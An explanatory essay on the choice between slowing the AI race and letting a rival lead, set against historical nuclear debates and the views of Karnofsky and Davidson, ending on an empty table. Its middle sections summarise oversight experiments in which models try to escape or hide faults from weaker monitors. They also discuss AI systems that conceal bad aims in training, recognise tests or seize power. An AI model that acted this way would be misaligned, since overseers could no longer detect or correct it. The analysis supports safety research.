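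If there was a 1 percent chance of a serious error in the ignition calculation, the chance of ignition given such an error would have had to be below 3 in 10,000 to keep the overall risk below three in a million. It may well have been, since an error would have had to overcome several separate safety margins. But secrecy kept outsiders from checking. Ord suggests the project could have asked one team to argue against proceeding and another to redo the analysis independently. Even in 1946, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental support.

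### The German bomb project

Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the Americans first tested an atomic bomb. The Americans had feared Germany as a rival, but it turned out to have been far behind.

In *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026), two physicists and a former diplomat go further and argue that Germany never started a bomb programme. Its scientists spent an estimated 10 million marks studying nuclear reactors during the war, compared with 2 billion for the V-2 rocket. They also never worked out how a bomb would function. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees from the Nazis, had done that in Britain in 1940, apparently within days, and their memorandum gave the British government something to act on. German officials never asked for an equivalent. Popp and colleagues conclude that Germany could not have built a uranium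 bomb, and could have built a few plutonium bombs only if it had begun a large project by about mid-1940, though even then they think success unlikely.

Ord nevertheless thinks the race was reasonable given what people knew. German chemists had discovered fission, and their government supported nuclear research before the American government took it seriously. Frisch later explained that he went ahead because he thought a German scientist had very probably had the same idea.

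During the war, the Allies had evidence that Germany was not close to a bomb, but it was hard to trust. German journals kept publishing work on nuclear physics and cosmic rays, about 500 papers in all, by scientists whom any bomb project would have needed. Peierls read the early ones and found no sign of a crash programme. In March 1944 Oppenheimer examined a paper that made the Germans look very far behind, but warned that it might be a deliberate deception. By November an American intelligence mission had concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*. The Manhattan Project continued. Popp and colleagues think that by 1944 it had become too large and costly to stop, and the war with Japan had not ended.

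Albert Einstein, who had signed a letter urging President Roosevelt to act, later said he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail to build a bomb. Soviet spies copied much of the American work, and Ord concludes that the atomic scientists, who had been trying to keep the weapon from Hitler, did quite a lot to help Stalin get it sooner.

The parallel with China is loose, because Chinese companies build advanced AI and release it publicly. It resembles the German case in the uncertainty over whether the Chinese state is racing for superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that it is. Whether a rival is racing can change the decision. If the rival in the previous section's invented example is not racing, and restraint adds 2 points of lock-in risk instead of 10, the break-even value rises from 0.8 to 4. Restraint is then better unless lock-in is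 more than four times as bad as extinction.

### Russell and Hook

After the war, people feared Soviet tyranny and a nuclear war that would end the world. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell changed his mind about which risk was worse to take.

Until 1949 only the United States had the bomb. Russell expected war to be an utter disaster once both sides had it, and he wanted an international authority to control nuclear weapons. He argued that while America still had its monopoly, it should press the Soviet Union to accept such an authority, by threatening war if necessary. In a 1948 letter he judged such a war worth fighting even if Soviet armies first overran Western Europe. He later denied that he had supported preventive war, then admitted in a 1959 BBC interview that he had favoured the threat and had been prepared to carry it out.

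By 1958 both sides had hydrogen bombs. Russell now held that if the Soviet Union refused any reasonable disarmament agreement, the West should disarm alone, even if communists then ruled the world. He argued that humanity could recover from tyranny, which can soften or fall, but not from extinction. He saw no contradiction with his earlier view, because he had wanted all along to prevent a war between two nuclear-armed sides. A threat might have achieved that when only America had the bomb, but ten years later the same threat might have caused the war.

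The American philosopher Sidney Hook, a former Marxist, answered him that year in the magazine *The New Leader*. Hook argued in part that if the West announced it would rather surrender than fight, Soviet leaders would have every reason to threaten war. He believed that they wanted to live too, so a West visibly ready to fight could probably avoid both war and surrender. Surrender would not guarantee survival either, he argued, since communist states might fight one another with nuclear weapons. That possibility seemed less far-fetched in 1969, when Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border.

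Hook also rejected the idea that survival comes before everything else. He wrote that people who will live on any terms will betray any cause and any person to stay alive. This is a powerful reply to someone who values only their own life, but it is weaker against Russell, who was worried about everyone's. A soldier who dies for freedom leaves other people to enjoy it, whereas extinction would leave nobody and would also kill people who never agreed to the risk.

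The Cold War ended without a nuclear war or a Soviet victory. This fits Hook's prediction that deterrence would hold, although it could have held by luck despite bad odds. It also fits Russell's view that tyranny can end, because Soviet rule softened after Stalin's death and collapsed in 1991. But if the West had surrendered, the regime would no longer have faced the foreign rivals that helped bring it down.

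Russell's argument from history is harder to apply to AI. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany after twelve years, and most other totalitarian regimes have ended or changed greatly, but North Korea's has lasted since 1948. If AGI would remove the usual causes of collapse, as Finnveden and colleagues argue, the past failures of tyrants are weak evidence of how long one with AGI would last. Gregory Kavka's rule compares only the total chance of disaster, so it would not account for how long a tyranny might last.

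### Jaspers's refusal to trade

The German philosopher Karl Jaspers, whom the Nazis had forced out of his professorship in 1937, took up the same dilemma in a 1958 book that appeared in English as *The Future of Mankind*. He thought the only problem equal to the atomic bomb was totalitarian rule, which destroys all liberty and human dignity. He wrote, "By one, we lose life; by the other, a life that is worth living."

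Jaspers did not think that bare survival justified accepting total domination, or that the value of freedom made the bomb acceptable. He also thought that a political arrangement could not remove the danger by itself. People would have to change how they thought and lived, and free countries would have to deserve their freedom.

This is less help to a government that must choose next month. If every available policy carries some risk of both disasters, the government has to accept more of one risk for less of the other, whether or not anyone states how much. Jaspers gives a better reason to look for policies that reduce both dangers, since people can agree on those without agreeing which danger is worse.

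During the war, the physicist Niels Bohr proposed bringing the Soviet Union into the atomic project as a partner, in the hope of preventing an arms race. Roosevelt was interested, but Winston Churchill blocked the idea. Ord thinks it would have given away little, because Soviet spies already had the secrets. Nobody can know whether it would have worked with Stalin.

### The Compton constant

Some AI researchers want developers to do what Compton asked of the bomb's designers. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), co-written by the physicist Max Tegmark, uses "Compton constant" to mean the probability that a race to AGI ends with humanity losing control. The paper calls the story about Compton apocryphal and gives his threshold as three in 100,000, ten times Buck's figure. Tegmark has estimated the constant at more than 90 percent.

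The paper measures how often a weaker AI can supervise a stronger one, an approach many developers hope will keep superintelligence under control. It does not calculate the constant. Engels and colleagues set language models against each other in four games, with one model trying to escape or deceive and another trying to stop it. They rated the models with Elo scores, which chess players use to predict results. When two players' scores in a game differ by 400 points, the weaker one should win about one time in 11.

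They then modelled a chain of supervision in which a trusted model checks a slightly more capable one, which becomes the trusted model for the next step. Smaller steps make each check easier but require more checks, all of which must succeed. If each of five checks works 90 percent of the time, all five work only 59 percent of the time. The success rates below are for the best number of steps when the final system is 400 points above the first supervisor in general ability.

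| Game | The supervisor's task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

Even in Debate, supervision fails about 48 percent of the time, roughly 160,000 times as often as Buck's three in a million. But a failure in one of these games is very different from losing control of the world. The hidden faults were often obvious to humans, and in Wargames another language model decided whether the AI had escaped. Some of the simplifications instead make supervision look more reliable, since real debaters might cooperate to fool the judge.

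The results also depend heavily on the game. In Debate and Wargames, more capable supervisors did better than weaker ones, but more capable attackers gained little. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from extra ability than supervisors did. Nobody knows which game a real attempt to control superintelligence would resemble.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could exaggerate every danger and still show that the fire would go out. AI researchers cannot do the same for a superintelligence, because the corresponding worst case is that it finds some way around every safeguard, and no known law rules that out. Testing also helps less with AI, because AI systems can often recognise a test. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) still lists measuring the reliability of chained supervision as a task for future research.

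Even with a good estimate of the Compton constant, a country would not know whether to stop. The constant describes the risk of the whole race, which might continue without that country. Its government would also need to know how much its own restraint would lower the chance of losing control. Compton did not address this question when he weighed an American bomb against Nazi rule.

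## Karnofsky's caution and competition frames

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation Open Philanthropy, took up a broader version of the choice Arthur Compton had weighed about one weapon and one enemy. In his Cold Takes essay *How to make the best of the most important century?*, he imagined AI that automates scientific research and sets off an explosion of productivity and new technology. People who expect something like this often give opposite advice, which Karnofsky sorted into two frames. The caution frame focuses on how carefully people build such AI, and the competition frame on who builds it first.

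### The caution frame

In the caution frame, the most important question is what kind of transition the world goes through. Karnofsky ranks four kinds from worst to best.

1. Misaligned AI: the systems spread through space and push humans aside or wipe them out.
2. Adversarial technological maturity: several powers have extremely advanced technology, and they race or fight one another to expand.
3. Negotiation and governance: countries plan ahead and agree on limits to expansion.
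4. Reflection: the world cooperates well enough to put off every irreversible step while people work out what future they want.

Adversarial technological maturity can happen even if alignment succeeds. Karnofsky supposes that AI systems do what their owners want, or that digital people (human minds that run as software) exist. Either could copy itself without limit, so a country that waited might find itself already outnumbered by a faster, less careful rival. Each side would therefore hurry, and might attack early to stop another from setting up a permanent regime. A single digital person and that person's copies could end up with lasting control of a large part of the galaxy. The fear of permanent dictatorship, which people usually cite as a reason for speed, is therefore also a reason for caution, because haste and hostility make one more likely.

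As an example of negotiation, Karnofsky suggests letting each country or person create a limited number of digital people, with human rights, in one region of space. His best case is Toby Ord's "long reflection", in which humanity takes its time and looks for a fair compromise between different views. He says hardly anyone has discussed how this would work.

Karnofsky's ranking implies that misalignment is usually worse than a human tyranny. In the earlier invented example, he would usually set *d*, the badness of lock-in compared with extinction, below 1, though he does not say how far below. He allows exceptions in a footnote, since a struggle that gave power to people who deliberately inflict suffering could be worse than misaligned AI.

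Someone who accepts the ranking mainly wants more time. Karnofsky suggests opposing hawkish foreign policy and creating an AI version of the Pugwash conferences, which aim to reduce the risk of war. He would also discourage governments and investors from pouring money into AI, and encourage labs to think hard before they publish research or build on it at larger scale. People would use the extra time to do alignment research, build trust between the great powers and understand the problem better.

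### The competition frame

Whoever leads when the explosion begins may make many of the decisions that follow. If one country is ahead, its government could decide how to regulate a flood of new technologies, and the leading companies would have unusual influence over that government. People in the competition frame ask whether the government is authoritarian, whether it understands the risks, and whether it would use AI to entrench one group's power. Karnofsky could not name a government he felt great about on this last question.

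A single action can look helpful in one frame and harmful in the other.

| Action | Caution frame | Competition frame |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up a lab with wise leaders | Harmful, because it leaves less time for safety work and gives other labs a reason to hurry | Helpful, because people with good judgement will make the early decisions |
| Take a hawkish line towards a rival state | Harmful, because it destroys the trust that an agreement needs | Helpful, if it keeps an authoritarian government from leading |
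| Discourage investment in AI at home | Helpful, because it buys time | Harmful, because a worse government may take the lead |

The lab in the first row could be every bit as wise as its backers believe, and the objection from caution would still stand.

Karnofsky calls the division a simplification. Competition is a strategy for the years before advanced AI, and a government that followed it might get far ahead and then use its lead to prevent a scramble among the powers. Someone who most fears misalignment might want one country to hurry now so that it has enough of a lead to slow down later. That plan works only if the leader does slow down when dangerous systems arrive, and if its rivals don't speed up just as much in response to its hurry.

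### Why Karnofsky expects people to overrate competition

Karnofsky takes both the caution and competition frames seriously and is quite uncertain which is more useful. But he expects the competition frame to win more support than it deserves, partly because people enjoy beating villains and, he thinks, are too sure which countries and companies are the good ones. Speeding up a favoured company is also usually more exciting and lucrative than urging everyone to be careful. And people readily fear falling behind a frightening rival, whereas misaligned AI reminds them of *The Terminator* and is harder to take seriously.

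These are reasons to suspect a bias, but they don't show whether the competition frame is right. A supporter of the frame could reply that people who have spent years thinking about misalignment have biases too.

In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, a later Cold Takes post, Karnofsky describes how a warning can backfire. Someone tries to persuade a friend that AI could soon be tremendously powerful and that building it carelessly could be disastrous. The friend accepts only the first point, which is easier to understand, and sets out to help the right country build AI as fast as possible. Karnofsky says he has seen something like this in several significant cases, but gives no examples. He worries most about national security officials, because he thinks governments are obsessed with staying ahead of other countries and pay less attention to dangers that threaten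 everyone. He therefore wants people to explain how a misaligned system could turn on its own makers, since a government that understood this would have less reason to want to be first.

### The difficulty of alignment

Karnofsky thinks the most important open question is how hard it is to align AI. If it is very hard, whoever wins the race will probably lose control of their AI, so their values hardly matter and rushing makes the worst outcome more likely. If it is easy, who wins matters a great deal.

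The choice also depends on how much extra time would help. If ten more years of research would achieve nothing, a two-year pause would only postpone the disaster. Even a problem that one year of careful work would solve could be fatal if no one in the race can spare that year.

To show how far specialists disagree, Karnofsky cites a survey by Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reported in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021). Bensinger sent it to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, at organisations including OpenAI and the Future of Humanity Institute. He asked how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity had not done enough technical safety research and, separately, because AI systems had not done what the people deploying them intended.

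The median answers were 20 percent for the first reason and 30 percent for the second, but individual answers ranged from under 5 percent to over 95 percent. Only 44 people responded, and Bensinger warned that their views may have affected whether they replied. Some of the spread may come from the wording. One respondent pointed out that the question could refer to a destroyed world or to a wonderful one that might have been better still. Another gave 20 percent for the first reason and 90 percent for the second because they thought technical research was necessary but far from sufficient.

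Researchers still disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites estimates that range from effectively zero to 99 percent.

In *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, a post from February 2022, Karnofsky argued that good arguments that alignment needs "heroic coordination" would justify spending heavily on persuasion and cooperation, while good arguments that it doesn't would justify speeding up the countries or labs most likely to use AI wisely. He also wanted research on how bad a world run by misaligned AI would be compared with a human dystopia, and thought it could be as useful as research on how likely misaligned AI is. He estimated that organisations employed fewer than 20 people full-time on questions like these.

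Later that year Karnofsky compared the problem to a race through a minefield in which a single mine could kill all the runners. A careful developer that goes too fast may set one off, but if it stops, reckless developers will run ahead. He hoped that careful developers could stay strong enough to hold the reckless ones back. The danger would remain even if alignment were easy, because some of the many developers might not bother with safety even if it took only about 10 percent more effort.

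### Rivals who don't want to slow down

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. That July, he argued in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, that the AGI race is not a coordination failure.

The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma both assume that each side prefers shared restraint to a shared race. Karnofsky thinks many of the people building AI prefer the race, some because they do not believe in the danger. Others, he suspects, would accept a 10 percent chance of destroying the world for a 10 percent chance of creating the most successful business in history. He said such people would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out, because they would have a better chance of winning and an easier time recruiting.

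Karnofsky then considers what would happen if everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies. He expects progress would slow slightly, mainly because fewer talented people would work on it. He would welcome the slowdown itself, but thinks the overall effect would be bad because the people still building AI would be the least worried about it.

Karnofsky still favours restraint by everyone. He said that if everyone thought as he does, the world would probably pause, and developers would need a very strong safety case before going further. But he does not think a company does wrong simply by competing. He compared competing to killing tigers that are trying to kill you in the wilderness, which nobody would call defecting in a prisoner's dilemma.

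The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that the model might have fitted better around 2019, when there were fewer companies and their leaders were more anxious. Karnofsky partly agreed but doubted that people would have done much with the extra time. Wiblin also suggested that some leaders might be more worried than they admit. Karnofsky replied that he knows a fair amount about what the big players say in different settings, and he would be very surprised if Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or China's AI developers secretly wished they could slow down.

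Outsiders can't check those private conversations, and Karnofsky is not neutral. He works for Anthropic and is married to its president, as he pointed out in the interview. The September 2026 appeal by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that at least some leaders would accept shared restraint. It is weak evidence, though, because they give up little by calling for a slowdown that depends on two governments.

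If Karnofsky is right, assurances between companies will not be enough. A company that is racing reluctantly may stop once it knows the others will, but somebody has to persuade or compel an enthusiastic one. Karnofsky sees no way to make the risk low unless governments require everyone to follow the same rules.

Karnofsky used similar reasoning in February 2026 to defend a change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities. Many readers had taken earlier versions as a promise to stop if the necessary safeguards were not ready, even if no other company stopped. Karnofsky led the work on a new version without that implied promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that there may be a long period when a company can't show that its system is safe but also can't convince anyone that it is dangerous. He expected that a company pausing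 alone during that period would look deluded and encourage its competitors. He thinks a lone pause could still be right in some future circumstances, but he doesn't trust anyone to define them in advance.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's main justification was a collective action problem, in which the danger depends on what all the leading developers do and Anthropic would fall behind if it slowed down alone. Karnofsky's own account is more pessimistic because he thinks some competitors would treat a pause by others as an opportunity.

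Karnofsky also described the danger differently in 2025. His 2021 ranking put misaligned AI at the bottom and human power struggles one step above it. In the interview, he said he cares most about preventing either AI systems or malicious humans from gaining more power than the rest of the world combined.

### Evidence on what people fear

Karnofsky expected the competition frame to come more naturally to most people. Surveys of experts are little help in testing this. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its 2023 survey of AI researchers reports a median answer of 5 percent to the questions about extinction. Few unworried researchers could have quit the survey early, since 95 percent of those who answered anything reached the final page. AI Impacts calculates that the median would still be 5 percent if all the missing answers had come from the least worried people. But we can't tell from an estimate of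 extinction risk whether the same researchers are more afraid of a dictator with AI.

American opinion polls come closer to posing this choice, and most voters prefer caution when asked to choose. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters favored developing AI carefully to manage potential risks to the United States, while two in ten favored rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The trade-off was more explicit in an April 2026 poll described in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, where a majority of voters still preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead.

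Polls that ask only about the rival give a different impression. In TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), which a technology industry group commissioned, 69 percent of 1,978 registered voters said they would be concerned if adversaries like China were winning the AI race. The question did not mention any downside to going faster. The poll took place in November 2025, less than a month before Fox published its own. If both samples represent the same voters, at least 49 percent would worry about China winning and still choose to go carefully, because TechNet's 69 percent and Fox's 80 percent add up to 149.

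Other polls also find support for both aims. Gallup reports that Americans favour US progress in AI, and that majorities also want government regulation and cooperation with other countries. Support for leadership is less consistent. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports majority support, but only 43 percent of US adults surveyed by Pew Research Center (2026) in June 2026 called US leadership extremely or very important. Another 22 percent gave it little or no importance, according to eMarketer's *Americans doubt US AI leadership as China gains an edge in perception*. Confidence in an American lead does not explain these answers, since 36 percent of Pew's respondents said China was more advanced and 12 percent said the United States was.

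The forced choices count against Karnofsky's prediction, at least for the general public, but they don't show that voters fear misalignment. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an Economist/YouGov poll in which 71 percent said AI was developing too fast and many worried about jobs and the economy. Someone who fears unemployment or fraud can prefer careful development without having thought about extinction. None of these questions required people to compare a loss of human control with Chinese domination.

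Karnofsky also worried more about governments than about the public, and here his prediction looks better. RAND notes that the US government's AI Action Plan opens by asserting that the country is in a race for global dominance in AI.

### Caring who leads without wanting speed

In his 2022 list of research questions, Karnofsky asked how much it matters which country develops transformative AI first and, separately, how much it matters whether the technology arrives five years sooner or later. Many people would answer both questions, and the answers can differ, because it may matter enormously who is ahead and still be a mistake for anyone to go fast.

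His own views combine parts of both frames. He told 80,000 Hours that he wants the United States and other democracies to stay ahead, because he supports democratic government, but that he would also like the world to move more slowly. He thinks a large American lead could make a deal easier. If two countries are level, either might win by breaking an agreement, but one that is well ahead can propose restraint from a position of strength. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he similarly argues that the company leading a race is often the most credible one to propose mutual restraint.

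Karnofsky does not want the leader to crush everyone else. He has wondered whether democracies should instead aim to get through the transition with the balance of power roughly unchanged, which rivals might find easier to accept. Wiblin worried that a rival would be more likely to attack first if American policy were to seek total victory.

If the United States reached AGI in 2030 and China in 2031, the American lead would be one year. The lead would be the same if both countries got there five years later. People who want the United States to be first therefore need a separate argument for getting there in 2030 rather than 2035.

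The caution and competition frames conflict when the United States can control only its own speed. Each month of delay then shortens its lead by about a month, and anyone who cares about both has to decide how much of the lead to give up. The conflict is weaker if China slows down too, or if the United States can protect its lead in other ways, such as by making its models harder to steal.

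## Extinction and permanent dictatorship compared: how bad and how likely

How much of its lead a country should give up for caution depends on how bad it would be for a rival to win. Writers on existential risk often class permanent dictatorship with extinction. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) similarly defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

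Both definitions measure a disaster by how much future good it prevents. Extinction prevents everything good that people might have gone on to do, and a regime that never lets them do it prevents nearly as much. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* adds a case in which a misaligned superintelligence takes over but conserves human beings, much as humans conserve giant pandas. That would be an existential catastrophe even though humanity survived.

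Two outcomes can belong to the same class without being equally bad. Some researchers who prioritize preventing suffering object that Bostrom's definition groups a future full of misery with an empty one. If a flourishing future has a value of 1 and an empty one has a value of 0, a permanent dictatorship worth 0.3 would lose 0.7. The badness of lock-in compared with extinction, *d*, would then be 0.7. If life under the regime were worse than an empty world, *d* would be above 1.

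### Davidson's comparison

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought asks the narrower question of whether, if someone is going to take over the world, it would be worse for a human to do it with AI's help or for the AI to do it. He leans towards thinking that the human would be worse.

Davidson starts from his view that today's AI systems are more patient, honest and selfless than people. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and ordinary life still rewards subtler kinds of selfishness. Developers reward a model for being helpful, honest and harmless, and they can monitor it far more closely than any society monitors its members.

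Good behavior in training is weak evidence of good aims, since a system hiding bad aims until it could act on them would behave just as well. Experiments with older models gave mixed results. A commenter on Davidson's first version, *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, cites one study in which GPT-3.5 cooperated in about 65 percent of prisoner's dilemma games, compared with 37 percent for humans. In another, groups of GPT-4o agents ended up with every agent refusing to help the others. The commenter notes that the models had nothing to gain or lose.

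Davidson worries that future systems will spend most of their training on automated tasks such as programming. This could teach them to make progress every minute and avoid anything the task doesn't strictly require. He thinks that if such systems took over, they might waste large parts of the future but still create a lot that humans would value. He suggests training a coding agent in a simulated company, where it has to treat colleagues and customers well.

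Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* that Davidson is right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. He would have accepted the argument if developers had kept to training on text plus a little human feedback. But he expected them to rely much more on rewarding results, which he thinks makes alignment harder. The difficulty of alignment therefore affects both how likely an AI is to take over and how bad the outcome would be if it did.

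The values of the average AI and the average person matter less here than the values of those that would seize power. Suppose, with invented numbers where higher is better, that people's values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while AI systems' values have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. If only those scoring below −1 seize power, the humans who do so average about −1.5 and the AI systems about −2.8. The AI systems that seize power would then have worse values than the humans who do, even though AI systems are better on average.

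Davidson thinks this picture exaggerates the danger from AI, because bad values are not the main reason a system would seize power. An AI with good aims might take over to pursue them if it did not respect the law or human control. A takeover would show that developers had failed to make the system accept control, but it would be weaker evidence that they had failed to give it good aims. One commenter, who expects very capable systems to have more or less random goals, replied that a takeover would hardly change that expectation.

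Davidson also doubts that AI would want anything truly alien, because he thinks humans and machines learn many of the same concepts. Another commenter objected that systems often learn goals their trainers never intended, such as identifying rulers instead of tumours in medical images. A ruler is still a concept people understand, but the commenter expected more capable systems to learn stranger goals, though they admitted having no strong evidence.

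Davidson expects any human who seizes control of the world to be unusually self-obsessed and ruthless, and perhaps vengeful or sadistic. An AI with strange aims would probably not want to be cruel. He acknowledges that a completely secure ruler would have less reason to mistreat people. He also gives competence a lot of weight, because a human could make enormous mistakes that a superintelligence would avoid, though a human who took an AI's advice might do just as well.

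Several commenters thought Davidson had given too little weight to extinction. One argued that hardly any capable person wants humanity to die out, whereas an AI pursuing almost any unintended goal might kill everyone as a side effect. Another replied that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed them, and that a dictator who could replace everyone with more agreeable machines might kill more than 95 percent of humanity. The first commenter answered that the survivors would still have a chance of a better world, which extinction would rule out.

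Commenters also disagreed about how far a dictator's cruelty would extend. One argued that dictators mostly care about what happens around them and might leave distant parts of space alone. Another replied that a ruler who wanted to live as long as possible would send machines to collect all the matter within reach.

Davidson compares AI takeover with takeover by one person or a small group, so his conclusion doesn't apply straightforwardly to an authoritarian state, which has factions, officials and established ways of sharing power. His conclusion also covers anyone who might seize power, including an American president or the head of an AI company. If human takeover is the worse outcome, that is a reason to prevent it everywhere, but it supports racing only if the rival is more likely to produce a dictator.

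Restraint makes a difference only in worlds where extra care would have turned failure into success. One commenter observed that an AI that was nearly aligned would be more likely to keep some human values. So a takeover that a modest delay could have prevented might be less terrible than the average one.

### Dictatorships worse than extinction

Some human rulers might create a future worse than an empty one. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) studies leaders with high levels of four traits: manipulativeness, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. It notes that Stalin gave detailed instructions for torture, and that Hitler ordered the filming of the executions of men who had tried to kill him and reportedly watched the film again and again.

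Both men depended on other people and eventually died. Althaus and Baumann imagine such a dictator with aligned AGI, who could live indefinitely by uploading their mind to a computer. Nobody would be left to restrain the dictator's sadism. They count this as both an existential risk and a suffering risk (s-risk), a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale.

A ruler can also cause enormous suffering without enjoying it. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* warns that fanatics may believe it is right to inflict extreme suffering on wrongdoers, and may count most of humanity as wrongdoers.

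Sadistic regimes can dominate the average even if they are rare. Suppose nine out of ten permanent dictatorships would be half as bad as extinction and one in ten, the sadistic ones, would be ten times as bad. The average value of *d* is then 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 10, or 1.45. Without the sadistic regimes it would be 0.5. The fact that most tyrants leave people alive therefore doesn't show that dictatorship is better than extinction, unless there is a reason to ignore the worst tyrants.

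But autocrats vary a great deal. Althaus and Baumann name Mikhail Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew among those who enacted relatively beneficial policies. They also admit that historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm, and that ideology and political instability may explain more of that harm than personality does. They expect malevolent leaders to take more risks with AI too, so the ruler most likely to inflict extreme suffering might also be the one most likely to lose control of AI.

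Bertrand Russell's argument that people can recover from tyranny also applies to terrible tyrannies, provided they end soon enough.

### How AI could make a dictatorship permanent

In his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes were bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky. In excerpts on Econlib (2005), he says that a totalitarian regime needs loyal successors if it is to last. But a regime with free countries as rivals must either expose its successors to foreign ideas, which may destroy their loyalty, or fall behind. Caplan therefore feared any technology that would solve the succession problem and any movement towards world government, which would remove the rivals.

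AI could solve the succession problem by outliving the ruler. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* describes a dictator who leaves an AI in charge of the state's military, surveillance and cybersecurity resources, with orders to keep pursuing the same aims. Error-correcting software would repair accidental changes to the AI's code, and the AI would move to new hardware as the old wore out. An exact copy would start with the same aims as the original, whereas a human heir can change their mind, as Gorbachev did.

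Soldiers and police can also bring down a dictator by refusing to shoot. A dictator with autonomous weapons would not need their cooperation, as long as nobody else could take control of the weapons. Automated surveillance and reliable lie detection could expose plotters before they organised. If machines also did most of the work, a general strike would put much less pressure on the dictator.

Pressure from abroad is harder to remove, because a dictator with perfect control at home could still lose a war. The regime would need enough of a lead to subdue its rivals, and would then have to watch for anyone developing technology that could threaten it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that an institution could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and let it defend itself. They don't argue that whichever country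 builds AGI first will reach such a position.

Even a world government might not last so long. An AI that never changes might handle unforeseen events badly, while one that keeps learning might drift from its original aims. New technology could also help dissidents communicate. Holden Karnofsky, whose 2021 essays relied on lock-in, called it one of the weakest points in his case. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he admits that his main discussion of it was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no detailed technical report behind it. *AGI and Lock-in* later filled part of that gap, but nobody can test a claim about millions of years.

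A regime could be very stable without being permanent. If it had a 1-in-10,000 chance of falling each year, it would have about a 90 percent chance of surviving for a thousand years but less than a 1-in-10,000 chance of surviving for 100,000. Whether the regime was permanent or only this stable would make almost no difference to the people living under it, but it would matter greatly to someone who cares about the next million years. If people could rebuild after the regime fell, it would have been a long interruption, while a permanent regime would mean the loss of nearly everything.

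### From being first to ruling the world

If an authoritarian state builds AGI first, several more things must happen before it can rule the world permanently.

1. The state keeps control of its AI.
2. Its lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage before rivals copy, steal or sabotage the technology.
3. Its leaders try to dominate the world and don't settle for security at home.
4. They overcome everyone who resists, including states with nuclear weapons.
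5. They agree on a system of rule that will outlast them.
6. That system never breaks down or reforms itself.

If each of the six steps had a 50 percent chance of happening, given the earlier ones, the chance of all six would be about 1.6 percent. At 80 percent each, it would be about 26 percent. People who agree that every step is more likely than not can therefore disagree widely about the result. The steps also make one another more likely, since an advantage big enough to subdue nuclear powers would probably make it easier to suppress revolt.

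There is little historical evidence about the fourth step, because no totalitarian state has come close to ruling everyone. According to 80,000 Hours, the British Empire at its peak held about a quarter of the world's land and people, and communist governments ruled about a third of humanity in the mid-1980s.

The list also leaves out other routes to lasting tyranny. A dictator could entrench a regime in one large country with technology that someone else invented, and 80,000 Hours thinks this kind of national takeover may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. A democracy could build AGI first and lose its freedom to whoever controlled it. A would-be dictator could gain control of a global institution that polices AI. An American lead in AI might prevent a foreign power from conquering the world, but it would not prevent all of these outcomes.

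### Published estimates

On 8 September 2026, after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning about superintelligence, Hubinger said he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent. According to TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, he considered current models low-risk but worried about superintelligence that arises when AI improves itself. He also said Anthropic had not found a way to align such a system.

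Forecasters with good records have generally given much lower figures. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters and AI experts exchanged arguments for months. The median superforecaster still put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent.

Caplan gave the best-known estimate for dictatorship, which he quotes on Econlib (2008). He puts a 5 percent chance on a world totalitarian government emerging within the next thousand years and lasting for at least a thousand. 80,000 Hours arrived at about 0.3 percent for roughly the next century by multiplying three guesses: a 25 percent chance that technology makes entrenchment possible, a 25 percent chance that someone then tries it, and a 5 percent chance that the attempt succeeds.

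| Who and when | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
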